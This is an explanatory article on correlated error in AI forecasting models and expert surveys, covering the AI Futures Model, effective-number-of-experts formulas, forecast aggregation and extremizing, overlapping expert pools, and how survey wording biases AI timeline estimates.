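# Correlated error in AI forecasting models: shared experts, interested informants and reused estimates

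## What AI forecasting models take as input, and why independence matters

AI forecasting means estimating the dates and probabilities of future AI capabilities, such as when software could do all the programming, or all the research, at a company that builds AI. Some forecasters rely on general judgement. Others calculate a date from a quantitative model, a set of equations for how computing power, human labour and better algorithms produce more capable systems. The model needs parameters, which are input numbers such as the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Many of these parameters lack good measurements, so forecasters use surveys, comparisons with other fields and their own guesses.

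Several sources are better than one as long as they don't have correlated error, which is a tendency to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Correlated error is hard to spot from the estimates alone, because ten matching estimates look the same whether ten people worked them out separately or nine of them took theirs from the tenth.

### The AI Futures Model

One example of an AI forecasting model is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its main output is a path over time showing how far AI systems can automate and speed up the software side of AI research. The modellers divide that path into three stages.

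Stage 1 ends with an Automated Coder, a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The modellers start from the trend in AI systems' time horizons, which is measured by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The modellers extend the trend and guess how long a horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. They project slower growth in the horizon if the growth of chips, investment and staff slows, and faster growth if AI speeds up its own developers' work or if each doubling of the horizon is easier to achieve than the last.

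Stage 2 concerns research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher in taste and leaves human researchers with nothing to add. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is at first, and how fast it improves. The speedup from coding is limited because experiments still need computing power. Stage 3 runs from there to superintelligence. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the modellers place superintelligence twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

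One feedback loop runs through all of this. Let C be the computing power that goes into training the leading system and S the software efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from each unit of computing. Their product, C × S, is the "effective compute", and it stands in for capability. Software efficiency grows according to

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

where R is research effort (taste multiplied by the rate at which the company gets through experiments) and β sets how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R / S^β. More effective compute gives better AI coders and better taste, which raise R, while the growth of S pushes the other way through β. Progress accelerates when R wins. With the median parameters, and with taste as the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than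 the one before. In 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter.

Some parameters describe the present, such as the current doubling time of the time horizon, and some describe the future supply of chips and staff. Others convert one quantity into another, such as by setting the horizon that counts as an Automated Coder, or determine the strength of the feedback. Some affect the forecast much more than others. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and identifies one, which determines whether successive horizon doublings get easier, that could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project states that only some of the values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

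### Where the numbers come from

A parameter value can come from measurement, elicitation, analogy or the modeller's own judgement. The horizon's doubling time is measured, but forecasters can still choose different values for it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened it from 5.5 months to 4 in one forecaster's version of the model and to 4.5 in another's.

The modellers used an analogy to estimate how quickly AI research taste improves. They had no long record of AI taste to extend, so they looked at how quickly AI systems had gone from ordinary to outstanding human performance on other metrics, and applied that pace to taste.

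Forecasters have little but judgement to go on when they estimate the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wonders in the December 2025 post whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take one of 100 years. The second figure is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings, so at a steady four months per doubling the choice between them moves the forecast date by more than three years. In the April 2026 update, one forecaster lowered his required horizon from three years to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

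Elicitation means asking people in a structured way for a number or a probability distribution. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with strong prediction records. METR asked them how likely it was that the rate of AI progress would more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027.

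They had to assume a speed for fully automated research because no company has yet run its research without human researchers, so no data set records it. Studies of today's tools measure partial help, with people still doing the rest, and forecasters disagree about how partial help scales up to full automation. A modeller would normally run a backtest, feeding in old data to see whether the model would have predicted what came next, but METR considers this probably not feasible here, since AI automated very little AI research before 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, adds that experts on AI have no track record at predicting human-level AI in particular. A mistaken consensus in this field can last for years, whereas one about tomorrow's weather is exposed the next day.

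### What a simulated interval includes

Since the inputs are uncertain, modellers usually give each parameter a range of values with probabilities attached. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer randomly draws a value for every parameter, solves the equations, records the date on which the milestone arrives, and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution of dates gives a median and an interval, such as the span from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which holds 80% of the runs.

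METR has a small, simple forecasting model with eight parameters. One is the share of AI research tasks that AI could already automate in January 2026, which METR puts between 25% and 50%. Each parameter's value is drawn from a triangular distribution, in which probability rises in a straight line to a most likely value and then falls in a straight line. The median run reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. The parameter ranges are educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from "asking around".

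An interval of this kind shows how far the dates spread if the equations and ranges are right, but leaves out the chance that they are wrong. Eli Lifland, who co-authored the AI Futures Model, adjusts for this by hand. With his parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. His own forecast was mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, and he moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

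The AI Futures Project's earlier model, built for *AI 2027*, assumed that software progress never got harder, though its makers did not realise they had assumed this. It also had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up from AI between the present and full coding automation. The AI Futures Project found that reworking that part of the model made the median-parameter date about two years later. Running the model more times would not have revealed the problem, because every run contained it.

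A more recent surprise went the other way. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI progress at the developer Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They treat this as a failure of the model and look for its causes. They may be right, but METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Outsiders can't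 yet tell how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the estimate.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose 100 people set their watches by a station clock that runs five minutes fast, and each person makes a small random error. If someone later averages the times on all the watches, the small errors mostly cancel because some watches are ahead of the station clock and others are behind it, but the average is still about five minutes fast.

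In symbols, the error of person i is b + eᵢ, where b is the part that everyone has in common and eᵢ is that person's own slip. The error of the average is

b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

If the slips are unrelated and have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the second term has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ at four minutes and 100 watches, that is 0.4 minutes, so the average falls within about a minute of a time that is five minutes wrong. Using 10,000 watches would only bring it closer to that wrong time. The slips are random error, and the five minutes are shared bias, the part of the error that all members of a pool have in common and that averaging cannot remove.

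If the station clock had been right, all 100 watches would have been roughly right too. An answer from a common source can be true, but the number of people who agree on it gives almost no information about whether the source is correct.

Forecasters might share errors because they had the same training, belong to the same circle of colleagues or read the same influential paper. Sarma and colleagues say that prediction platforms can, in theory, cancel out individual biases, but warn that participants may skew systematically towards one type of technologist. Experts share some errors and not others, and a short formula gives the number of fully independent experts that would be equivalent to such a group.

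### Four ways of losing independence

The most familiar way for forecasts to lose independence is to draw on the same experts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a separate forecast for each of its three authors. An important input is "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, along with its growth rate. Kokotajlo read survey figures from Anthropic as suggesting that uplift minus one was doubling about every 3.5 months. He settled on five months, in part out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both had the impression that growth was slower. Deferring to colleagues who may know better is reasonable and requires no motive to mislead. But Lifland's opinion now affects both his own forecast and Kokotajlo's, so a reader who treats the two as independent counts some of it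 twice. The field is small enough for this to happen often; Mother Jones calls the nonprofits that dominate AI safety "a small world".

Informants with a stake in the answer can err in the same direction even if they don't know one another. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, the average answer was that AI made them four times as fast. A METR study of developers found a speedup factor, or uplift, of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo chose 2. Lifland and colleagues offer a simple extrapolation in which uplift minus one doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20, the level they associate with an Automated Coder. Starting from 2, this takes a little over four doublings and ends in May 2028. Starting from the staff's figure of 4, it ends around September 2027.

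The staff were rating their own employer's product, and questioning twice as many of them would not remove a bias they all share. Their stake in the company is one possible explanation. Another is that people overestimate how much AI helps them, as they did in an earlier METR study that the AI Futures Project cites.

Reused estimates can cause correlated error even without shared experts or interested informants. This happens when one measurement, however careful, reaches a conclusion through several papers or models and readers count it each time. The technology writer Ramez Naam observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that well-known charts of an approaching AI takeoff often rest on the same METR concept and data set. Kokotajlo has pointed to a possible flaw in those data: the people who timed the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who timed the shorter ones.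 He doubts that it matters much. If it does, it distorts all the charts that use the data, and their agreement would not reveal the error. Kokotajlo also calls the METR trend the best single source of evidence available, which largely explains why so many forecasters use it.

A simulation that draws related parameters independently can produce the wrong probabilities, even if every input is accurate and comes from a separate source. In METR's eight-parameter model, 99% automation comes after 2036 only if AI capability translates slowly into automated work and software improvements also become much harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one-in-ten chance. If the computer draws them independently, as METR's does, both occur in one run out of 100. If a common cause always brought them together, such as AI research being harder than anyone thought, both would occur in one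 run out of ten. The late date would then be ten times as likely, although the range for each parameter and the quality of the evidence behind it would be the same. The AI Futures Model does link some of its parameters, those for how quickly coding and research taste improve.

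## How much several correlated experts are worth

In the station-clock example the shared error was a fixed five minutes, but experts' shared errors are less regular. A group may err in one direction on one question and in the other on the next, and its members also make mistakes of their own. How much a second or a twentieth expert adds depends on how large the shared errors are compared with the individual ones.

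### The effective number of experts

The usual measure is the correlation between two experts' errors, written ρ (rho). It is 0 if one expert's error gives no clue to the other's and 1 if they always make the same error. Take n equally good experts whose errors average out to zero over many questions. Each expert's error has a variance of σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and every pair of experts has the same ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors then contains n variances of σ², one for each expert, and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each expert paired with each other expert. Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n², which leaves

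(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of k independent experts would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of experts, which is the number of fully independent experts who would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty experts with a ρ of 0.3 are worth 20/6.7, or about 3, independent experts. As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 3.33 here.

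The variance of the average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. The first term is the shared error, which does not depend on n and so creates the ceiling. The second is the private error, which shrinks as more experts are added. If each expert's forecast of a date has a standard error of ten years, the average of 20 independent experts has a standard error of 2.2 years. With a ρ of 0.3 it is 5.8 years, and no number of additional experts would bring it below 5.5.

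| Experts consulted | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

The result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Clemen and Winkler modelled sources whose errors follow a joint distribution, mainly the normal, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

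The formula can help decide whom to ask next. A 21st expert from the same group raises the effective number from 2.99 to 3.00. An equally good expert whose errors are uncorrelated with the group's raises it to 3.99 if the newcomer gets a quarter of the total weight. In a plain average of all 21, the effective number reaches only 3.27, because the newcomer gets just 1/21 of the weight. With the right weight, even an outsider whose typical error was eight times as large as everyone else's would add as much as the 21st insider. These figures assume that the outsider's errors average out to zero, but an expert can be independent of the group and still err consistently in one direction.

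In real groups, some pairs of experts are more correlated than others. But for a plain average of equally good experts, the formula still holds if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs.

### Why experts make the same errors

Experts in one field often share training, colleagues, reading, data and methods. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a model to find out which of these causes matters most. Each expert in the model sees a set of cues, such as medical test results or economic indicators, and forms an opinion by adding up the weighted cues, with some random error. Two experts' opinions correlate more strongly if the cues correlate with one another, if there are more cues, or if the experts weight them alike. The opinions correlate less if the experts make larger random errors or put most of their weight on a few cues.

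Over most of the range that the researchers examined, the correlation between the cues had the largest effect. For example, if every pair among eight cues has a correlation of 0.5, one expert could average the first four cues and another the last four. The experts would have no evidence in common, but by the researchers' equations their opinions would still correlate at 0.8, leaving random error aside. If each had relied on only one cue, different from the other's, the correlation would be 0.5. Averaging four cues raises the correlation because it cancels much of what is peculiar to each cue and keeps what all eight have in common. Two AI forecasters may be in this position if one follows coding benchmarks and the other follows time horizons.

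Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts, who rated unnamed players from four or five statistics each. The raters' opinions correlated at 0.88 in the group whose statistics had an average correlation of 0.74, and at 0.61 in the group whose statistics had an average correlation of 0.27. The model's predictions for all four groups were within 0.08 of the observed correlations. The test was small, and the researchers had estimated the raters' weights and random error from the same ratings they used to test the model.

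Correlations this high are common elsewhere. In an older study that Broomell and Budescu describe, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell in a year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The formula uses the correlation between errors, whereas the 0.60 is between the forecasts themselves. If the errors were also correlated at 0.60, the 13 forecasters would be worth 1.6 independent ones.

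### Experts who agree because they are right

Suppose someone reads 20 outdoor thermometers, whose errors are unrelated, every day for a year. The readings are highly correlated because they all follow the temperature. If the temperature's variance over the year is nine times the variance of one thermometer's error, any two sets of readings correlate at 0.9. Entering 0.9 into the formula would make the 20 thermometers worth 1.1 independent ones. The correct ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0, so they are worth 20.

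Experts who all know their subject give similar answers because the answers are right, so their agreement is no reason to discount them. The reason to discount them would be a tendency to make the same errors. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a medical example in which one test for a disease is more likely to produce a false positive when another test has produced one. Two accurate tests will agree about most patients whether or not they have this fault. To know how much a second positive result adds, a doctor has to find out whether the tests give false positives for the same people.

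Broomell and Budescu do put the correlation between opinions into the same expression, but they use it to calculate the squared correlation between the experts' average and the truth, divided by that of a single expert. For the thermometers, the squared correlation rises from 0.90 for one instrument to 0.994 for the average of 20. That is a factor of only 1.1, even though the error variance falls to a twentieth, because the value for a single thermometer was already close to the maximum of 1.

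Broomell and Budescu also asked whether experts' opinions correlate just because the experts are accurate. If each expert's opinions correlate with the truth at v, then two experts' opinions must correlate with each other at 2v² − 1 or higher. The baseball raters had an average v of 0.66, which puts the minimum at −0.13, far below the observed correlations of 0.61 to 0.88. They conclude that accuracy alone is a weak explanation.

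That minimum is a lenient test, since experts reach it only if their errors are exact opposites. If their errors were unrelated, their opinions would correlate at v², which is 0.44 for the baseball raters. The observed correlations are also higher than this, so the raters shared errors. Removing the part of the correlation due to the players' actual values leaves a correlation between errors of roughly 0.3 in the least correlated group and 0.8 in the most correlated one. These figures are approximate because the value used for v, 0.66, is an average over all 16 raters, but this is the kind of correlation to use in the formula. The researchers could compute v only because they knew the players' actual values.

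### Two forecasts of 2/3

The simplest example of the same problem for probabilities is a coin example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014). A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone picks one at random. Two forecasters each see a flip of the chosen coin land heads, and each reports a probability that the coin is two-headed. Before the flip, the odds were 1 to 1. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so the odds become 2 to 1, and both forecasters report 2/3.

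If they watched the same flip, their reports contain only one piece of evidence, and the right combined forecast is 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, so the odds double again to 4 to 1 and the right combined forecast is 4/5. The reports are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can be right in both.

If 20 forecasters all report 2/3, the combined odds are more than a million to one when each report rests on a separate flip, but only 2 to 1 when they all rest on the same flip. Kahn (2012) derives a rule for the cases in between in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*. It applies to equally good forecasters who are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 70% happen 70% of the time. From a starting point of 50%, the rule raises their typical odds to the power n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is again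 the effective number of experts. Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation that remains once the outcome is fixed, so agreement that comes from the truth does not reduce the effective number. With a ρ of 0.3, twenty reports of 2/3 give odds of about 2³, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%.

Satopää and colleagues use the coin to introduce their partial information framework. Statisticians had usually treated differences between forecasters as measurement error, as if everyone were estimating the same true probability and missing it by a random amount. Averaging is the natural remedy for such error. In the partial information framework, forecasts differ because each forecaster correctly assesses a different part of the available information. Two people who hear the same campaign speech can use different parts of it if one attends to the content and the other to the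 crowd.

One version of the framework assumes a pool of many small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive, and each forecaster sees only the sum of some of the pieces. If two forecasters each see 30% of the pool and each report a probability of 70%, the best combined forecast is 70% if they saw the same pieces, 77% if half of what each saw was shared, and 92% if they saw entirely different pieces.

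### Pushing an average towards 0 or 1

A plain average gives 70% in all three cases. Forecasters who suspect this is too cautious can extremize, which means moving the average closer to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. People did this for years because it improved scores, without much theory about how far to move the average. In the partial information framework, the right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

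Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, describes two doctors examining the same patient. One sees only an MRI scan and gives a 90% probability that the patient is healthy. The other sees only a blood test and also says 90%. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident than either doctor, but any average, including the median, gives 90%. Satopää finds the same pattern in the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of probability forecasts of political and economic events. The questions called for considerable specialised knowledge, which forecasters probably held in different amounts. Moving the average forecast away from 50% made it significantly more accurate.

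Averages do well when everyone has the same evidence. At a country fair in 1906, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. They had all looked at the same animal, so there was little private information to add up, and their misjudgements cancelled out. People can share evidence without sharing errors, as they did here. If something about the ox had made it look heavier to everybody, the average would have been too high.

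Satopää and colleagues prove that extremizing an average forecast slightly, by moving it towards the nearer extreme, is more likely to help than to harm whenever calibrated forecasters hold different amounts of information. They expect the best adjustment to be larger when the forecasters are more numerous, more expert or more varied, and smaller when they collaborate, share resources or face a hard problem. Forecasters of advanced AI often work from the same few trends, discuss them and face a very hard problem, so this reasoning gives little support for extremizing their average.

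The proof also depends on calibration. Satopää and colleagues deliberately set bias aside and deal only with noise. If a whole group leans the same way, extremizing moves its average further in the wrong direction. For example, if the average is 70% for a type of event that happens half the time, pushing the forecast to 85% raises its expected squared error from 0.29 to 0.37. No group has a track record on human-level AI, so none can show that its forecasts on the subject are calibrated.

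### Estimating the correlation

An error is the difference between a forecast and what happened. Until the outcome is known, forecasters can see how far apart their answers are, but not how far the whole group is from the truth.

Suppose 20 experts forecast a date and their answers have a standard deviation of ten years. Two explanations fit these answers equally well. In the first, each expert has a standard error of ten years and the errors are uncorrelated, so the average has a standard error of 2.2 years. In the second, each expert has a standard error of 20 years and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.75. The spread is still ten years, because a shared error moves all the answers together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but the average has a standard error of 17.5 years.

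A single outcome would not settle the matter either. It would reveal the group's shared error on one question, and an estimate of how large such errors usually are takes many questions. Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, work out how many a forecaster would need to learn a nearly optimal rule for combining experts. Each sample in their model is one question, with every expert's forecast and the outcome. Let ε be the allowed gap between the learned rule and the best possible one, measured as an average squared difference. If each expert's private evidence can take m different forms, and the experts may depend on one another in any way at all, the number of samples must grow at least as fast as

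m^(n−2) / ε

apart from logarithmic factors. Even if m is only 2, going from 10 experts to 20 multiplies this bound by 1,024. If instead the experts' evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed, about 1/ε² samples are enough, however many experts there are. The difficulty comes from having to learn which experts tend to be misled together, and the number of possible combinations explodes as the group grows. By comparison, Lin and Chen cite earlier studies of forecast combination that had between 24 and 100 samples.

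This is a worst case. Assuming that all pairs of experts have the same ρ leaves only one number to estimate, and a moderate set of resolved questions might give a usable value. Those questions would still have to resemble the one being forecast, because Lin and Chen's model draws past and future questions from the same distribution.

*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to estimate, without using any outcomes, how much forecasters' information overlaps. It assumes that every forecaster is calibrated. Better-informed forecasters then give forecasts that vary more from question to question, because they move further from the starting probability, and the covariance between two forecasters' answers measures how much information they share. The method was more accurate than the usual averages on political forecasts and on 416 students' guesses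 of the weights of 20 people in photographs. However, the assumption of calibration can only be tested with outcomes, and a bias common to all the forecasters would violate it without being detectable from the forecasts.

Forecasters have no outcomes from which to measure ρ for events that have never occurred, such as a company running its AI research without people. They can measure it on questions that do resolve, such as next year's benchmark scores, and assume that it carries over, but it may not. The main uncertainty about full automation is how today's partial help scales up, which hardly affects next year's scores, so a group could have nearly unrelated errors on short-range questions and a large shared error on the long-range one. Conversely, a surprise release could throw off everyone's forecast for next year and make little difference to the date of full automation. Even the first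 company to automate its research fully will provide only one outcome, shared by all forecasters.

Any value of ρ for these forecasts is therefore a judgement, and small differences matter a lot when ρ is low. Twenty experts are worth 6.9 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, but only 3.0 if it is 0.3. The ceiling is easier to use because it requires only a minimum value for ρ. Someone confident that ρ is at least 0.2 can conclude that a survey of any size is worth at most five independent experts.

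## Forecasts drawn from overlapping groups of experts

Nobody can yet measure how strongly AI forecasters' errors correlate, so careful readers instead check whom each forecaster asked, which is easier. An expert pool is the set of people whose judgements a survey or model uses, and two pools overlap when they share members. People can also connect two studies without answering either, by writing the questions, commenting on drafts or funding the work.

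### Counting shared names

The simplest measure of overlap is the number of names shared by two lists, divided by the length of the shorter list. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report on two surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that polls AI researchers, and thank 48 people by name for their help. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, thank 26 people for comments on a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Three people are on both lists (Nick Beckstead, Isabel Juniewicz and Jaime Sevilla), an overlap of 12%. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funded both projects. People close to the AI Futures Model also contributed to both. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt helped with the surveys, and Eli Lifland commented on the institute's study.

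Helpers and commenters can influence a survey's questions and how its organisers present the answers, but being thanked doesn't mean their forecasts are in the data. Overlap between groups of respondents matters most, and outsiders can't count it because the organisers keep respondents anonymous.

Even a full list of respondents would be an incomplete guide. Take two panels of n experts each, with m members in common, and let the errors of any two different experts correlate at ρ. The errors of the two panels' averages then correlate at

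(ρ + (1 − ρ)m/n²) / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0, this reduces to m/n, so the averages of two panels that share half their members correlate at 0.5. If ρ is 0.3 and each panel has 20 experts, the averages correlate at 0.95 when the panels share half their members and at 0.90 when they share none. Adding a second panel of 20 new people would raise the effective number of experts, by the formula for it, only from 2.99 to 3.15.

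Forecasts that name some of the same experts may therefore share errors, but having no names in common is only weak evidence that they are independent. Knowing where the organisers looked for their experts is more useful than comparing names.

### Where the main pools come from

AI Impacts surveys the widest pool of experts. It emails researchers who published in leading AI venues the year before, pays those who take part, and tells them little about the subject until they have agreed. In 2022 it wrote to researchers from two conferences, and 738 people (17%) answered. In 2023 it expanded to six venues, and 2,778 people (15%) answered. The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 and reports answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers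 wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

At least five out of six people on these lists did not reply, so the respondents might differ from the rest. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such differences in the 2022 and 2023 data and found no large ones. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so enthusiasts for the subject probably did not dominate the sample. But this also means that most respondents were answering questions outside their own work, and they may have relied on the same news as everyone else.

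The dates are consistent with that. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved by one year. Then ChatGPT came out, and a survey fourteen months after the 2022 one put the date 13 years earlier. The change of venues doesn't explain the jump, since respondents from the two original conferences held much the same opinions as the full sample. Thousands of people reconsidering separately would have moved in both directions, whereas news they all saw would move most of them the same way. The news may well have justified the move, but if so, the earlier average was too late for a reason that hundreds of respondents shared.

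The organisers of the latest survey also think it under-represents the companies at the frontier of AI, which now publish less in the venues it draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Including too few company researchers could therefore make the survey's answers more sceptical about such growth.

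Superforecasters come from a much smaller pool. Good Judgment Inc. keeps the roster, and people join it by forecasting accurately, mostly on short-range geopolitical and economic events. In 2022, 80 of them joined 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a four-month exercise run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Far fewer people answered each question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a date for "advanced AI" based on forecasts from at most 34 superforecasters and nine AI specialists.

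The institute has also run a standing panel since June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers its first three surveys. Superforecasters also took part in METR's pilot survey on faster AI progress and in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. When several of these studies report low probabilities from superforecasters, some of those forecasts may come from the same individuals, and nearly all will come from people who learned to forecast in the same kind of tournament.

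For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited differently because they wanted two groups who disagreed. The 11 "skeptics" were nine generalist superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists. They were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which was funding the study, and by the wider effective altruism community, where many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median AI expert in the XPT had given a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by the same year.

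The later study used a somewhat broader definition of catastrophe, which included permanent collapse as well as extinction, but this alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. Recruiting by referral selected people who already took the risk seriously. That suited a study of why people disagree, but it makes 25% useless as an estimate of what AI specialists in general believe. The skeptics' 0.1% is also useless for that purpose.

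Some parameters depend on even smaller groups. The AI Futures Model assumes that research taste rises by a constant factor with each standard deviation of skill. In an example using the model's figures, a top researcher about three standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median taste, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste. Limits built into the model slow this growth at very high skill levels.

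The model's makers checked the assumption within the human range using answers from 12 people. The gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was almost the same as between the median and the top, with a ratio of 1.01 if the population is 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it is 100. One of the makers advises treating the result with great caution. If the respondents' errors correlate at 0.3, the 12 respondents are equivalent to 2.8 independent experts. Even if their errors were independent, their agreement would be weak evidence about abilities beyond the human range, because none of them has worked with a researcher nine standard deviations above the median.

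### Question wording as a shared error

Everyone who answers a survey question reads the same words, so the wording can give them a shared bias. The AI Impacts surveys contain an unusually clear case, because they include two versions of a question about the automation of everything people do. One version is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other is when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast reaches 50% by the years below.

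| Survey taken | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, or at most slightly later.

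If both questions in the 2023 survey refer to the same moment, the two answers, 2047 and 2116, put a minimum on the shared error even before the event happens. At least one of them must be wrong by 34.5 years or more, whatever the true date is. With 1,714 answers to the first question and 774 to the second, chance differences between respondents could account for only a small part of that error.

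Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Respondents answered the question about all occupations after forecasting the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have pushed their answers later. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought the two questions described different events, in which case part of the gap would reflect a real difference in when they expected each one.

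A second comparison is cleaner because AI Impacts assigned the question wordings at random. In 2023 it asked half the respondents for the years by which an event would reach given probabilities, and the other half for the probabilities of the event by given years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first half's answers and 34 years away in the second half's. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and there is no particular reason to expect the combination to be right.

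Each survey respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a smooth curve to each set of three and then merge the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and the analyst's choices apply to every respondent at once.

The answer format can affect estimates of very small probabilities more than the respondent's knowledge does. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When respondents could answer "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, the estimate was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The respondents were members of the public, and Grace and colleagues suggest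 that AI researchers' quantitative training may keep their answers from varying this much.

Superforecasters' answers also depend on wording. In the XPT, they gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", defined as a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests of knowledge and skill. In a follow-up survey, they gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. They gave a 3.75% chance by 2070 of "transformative AI", defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%.

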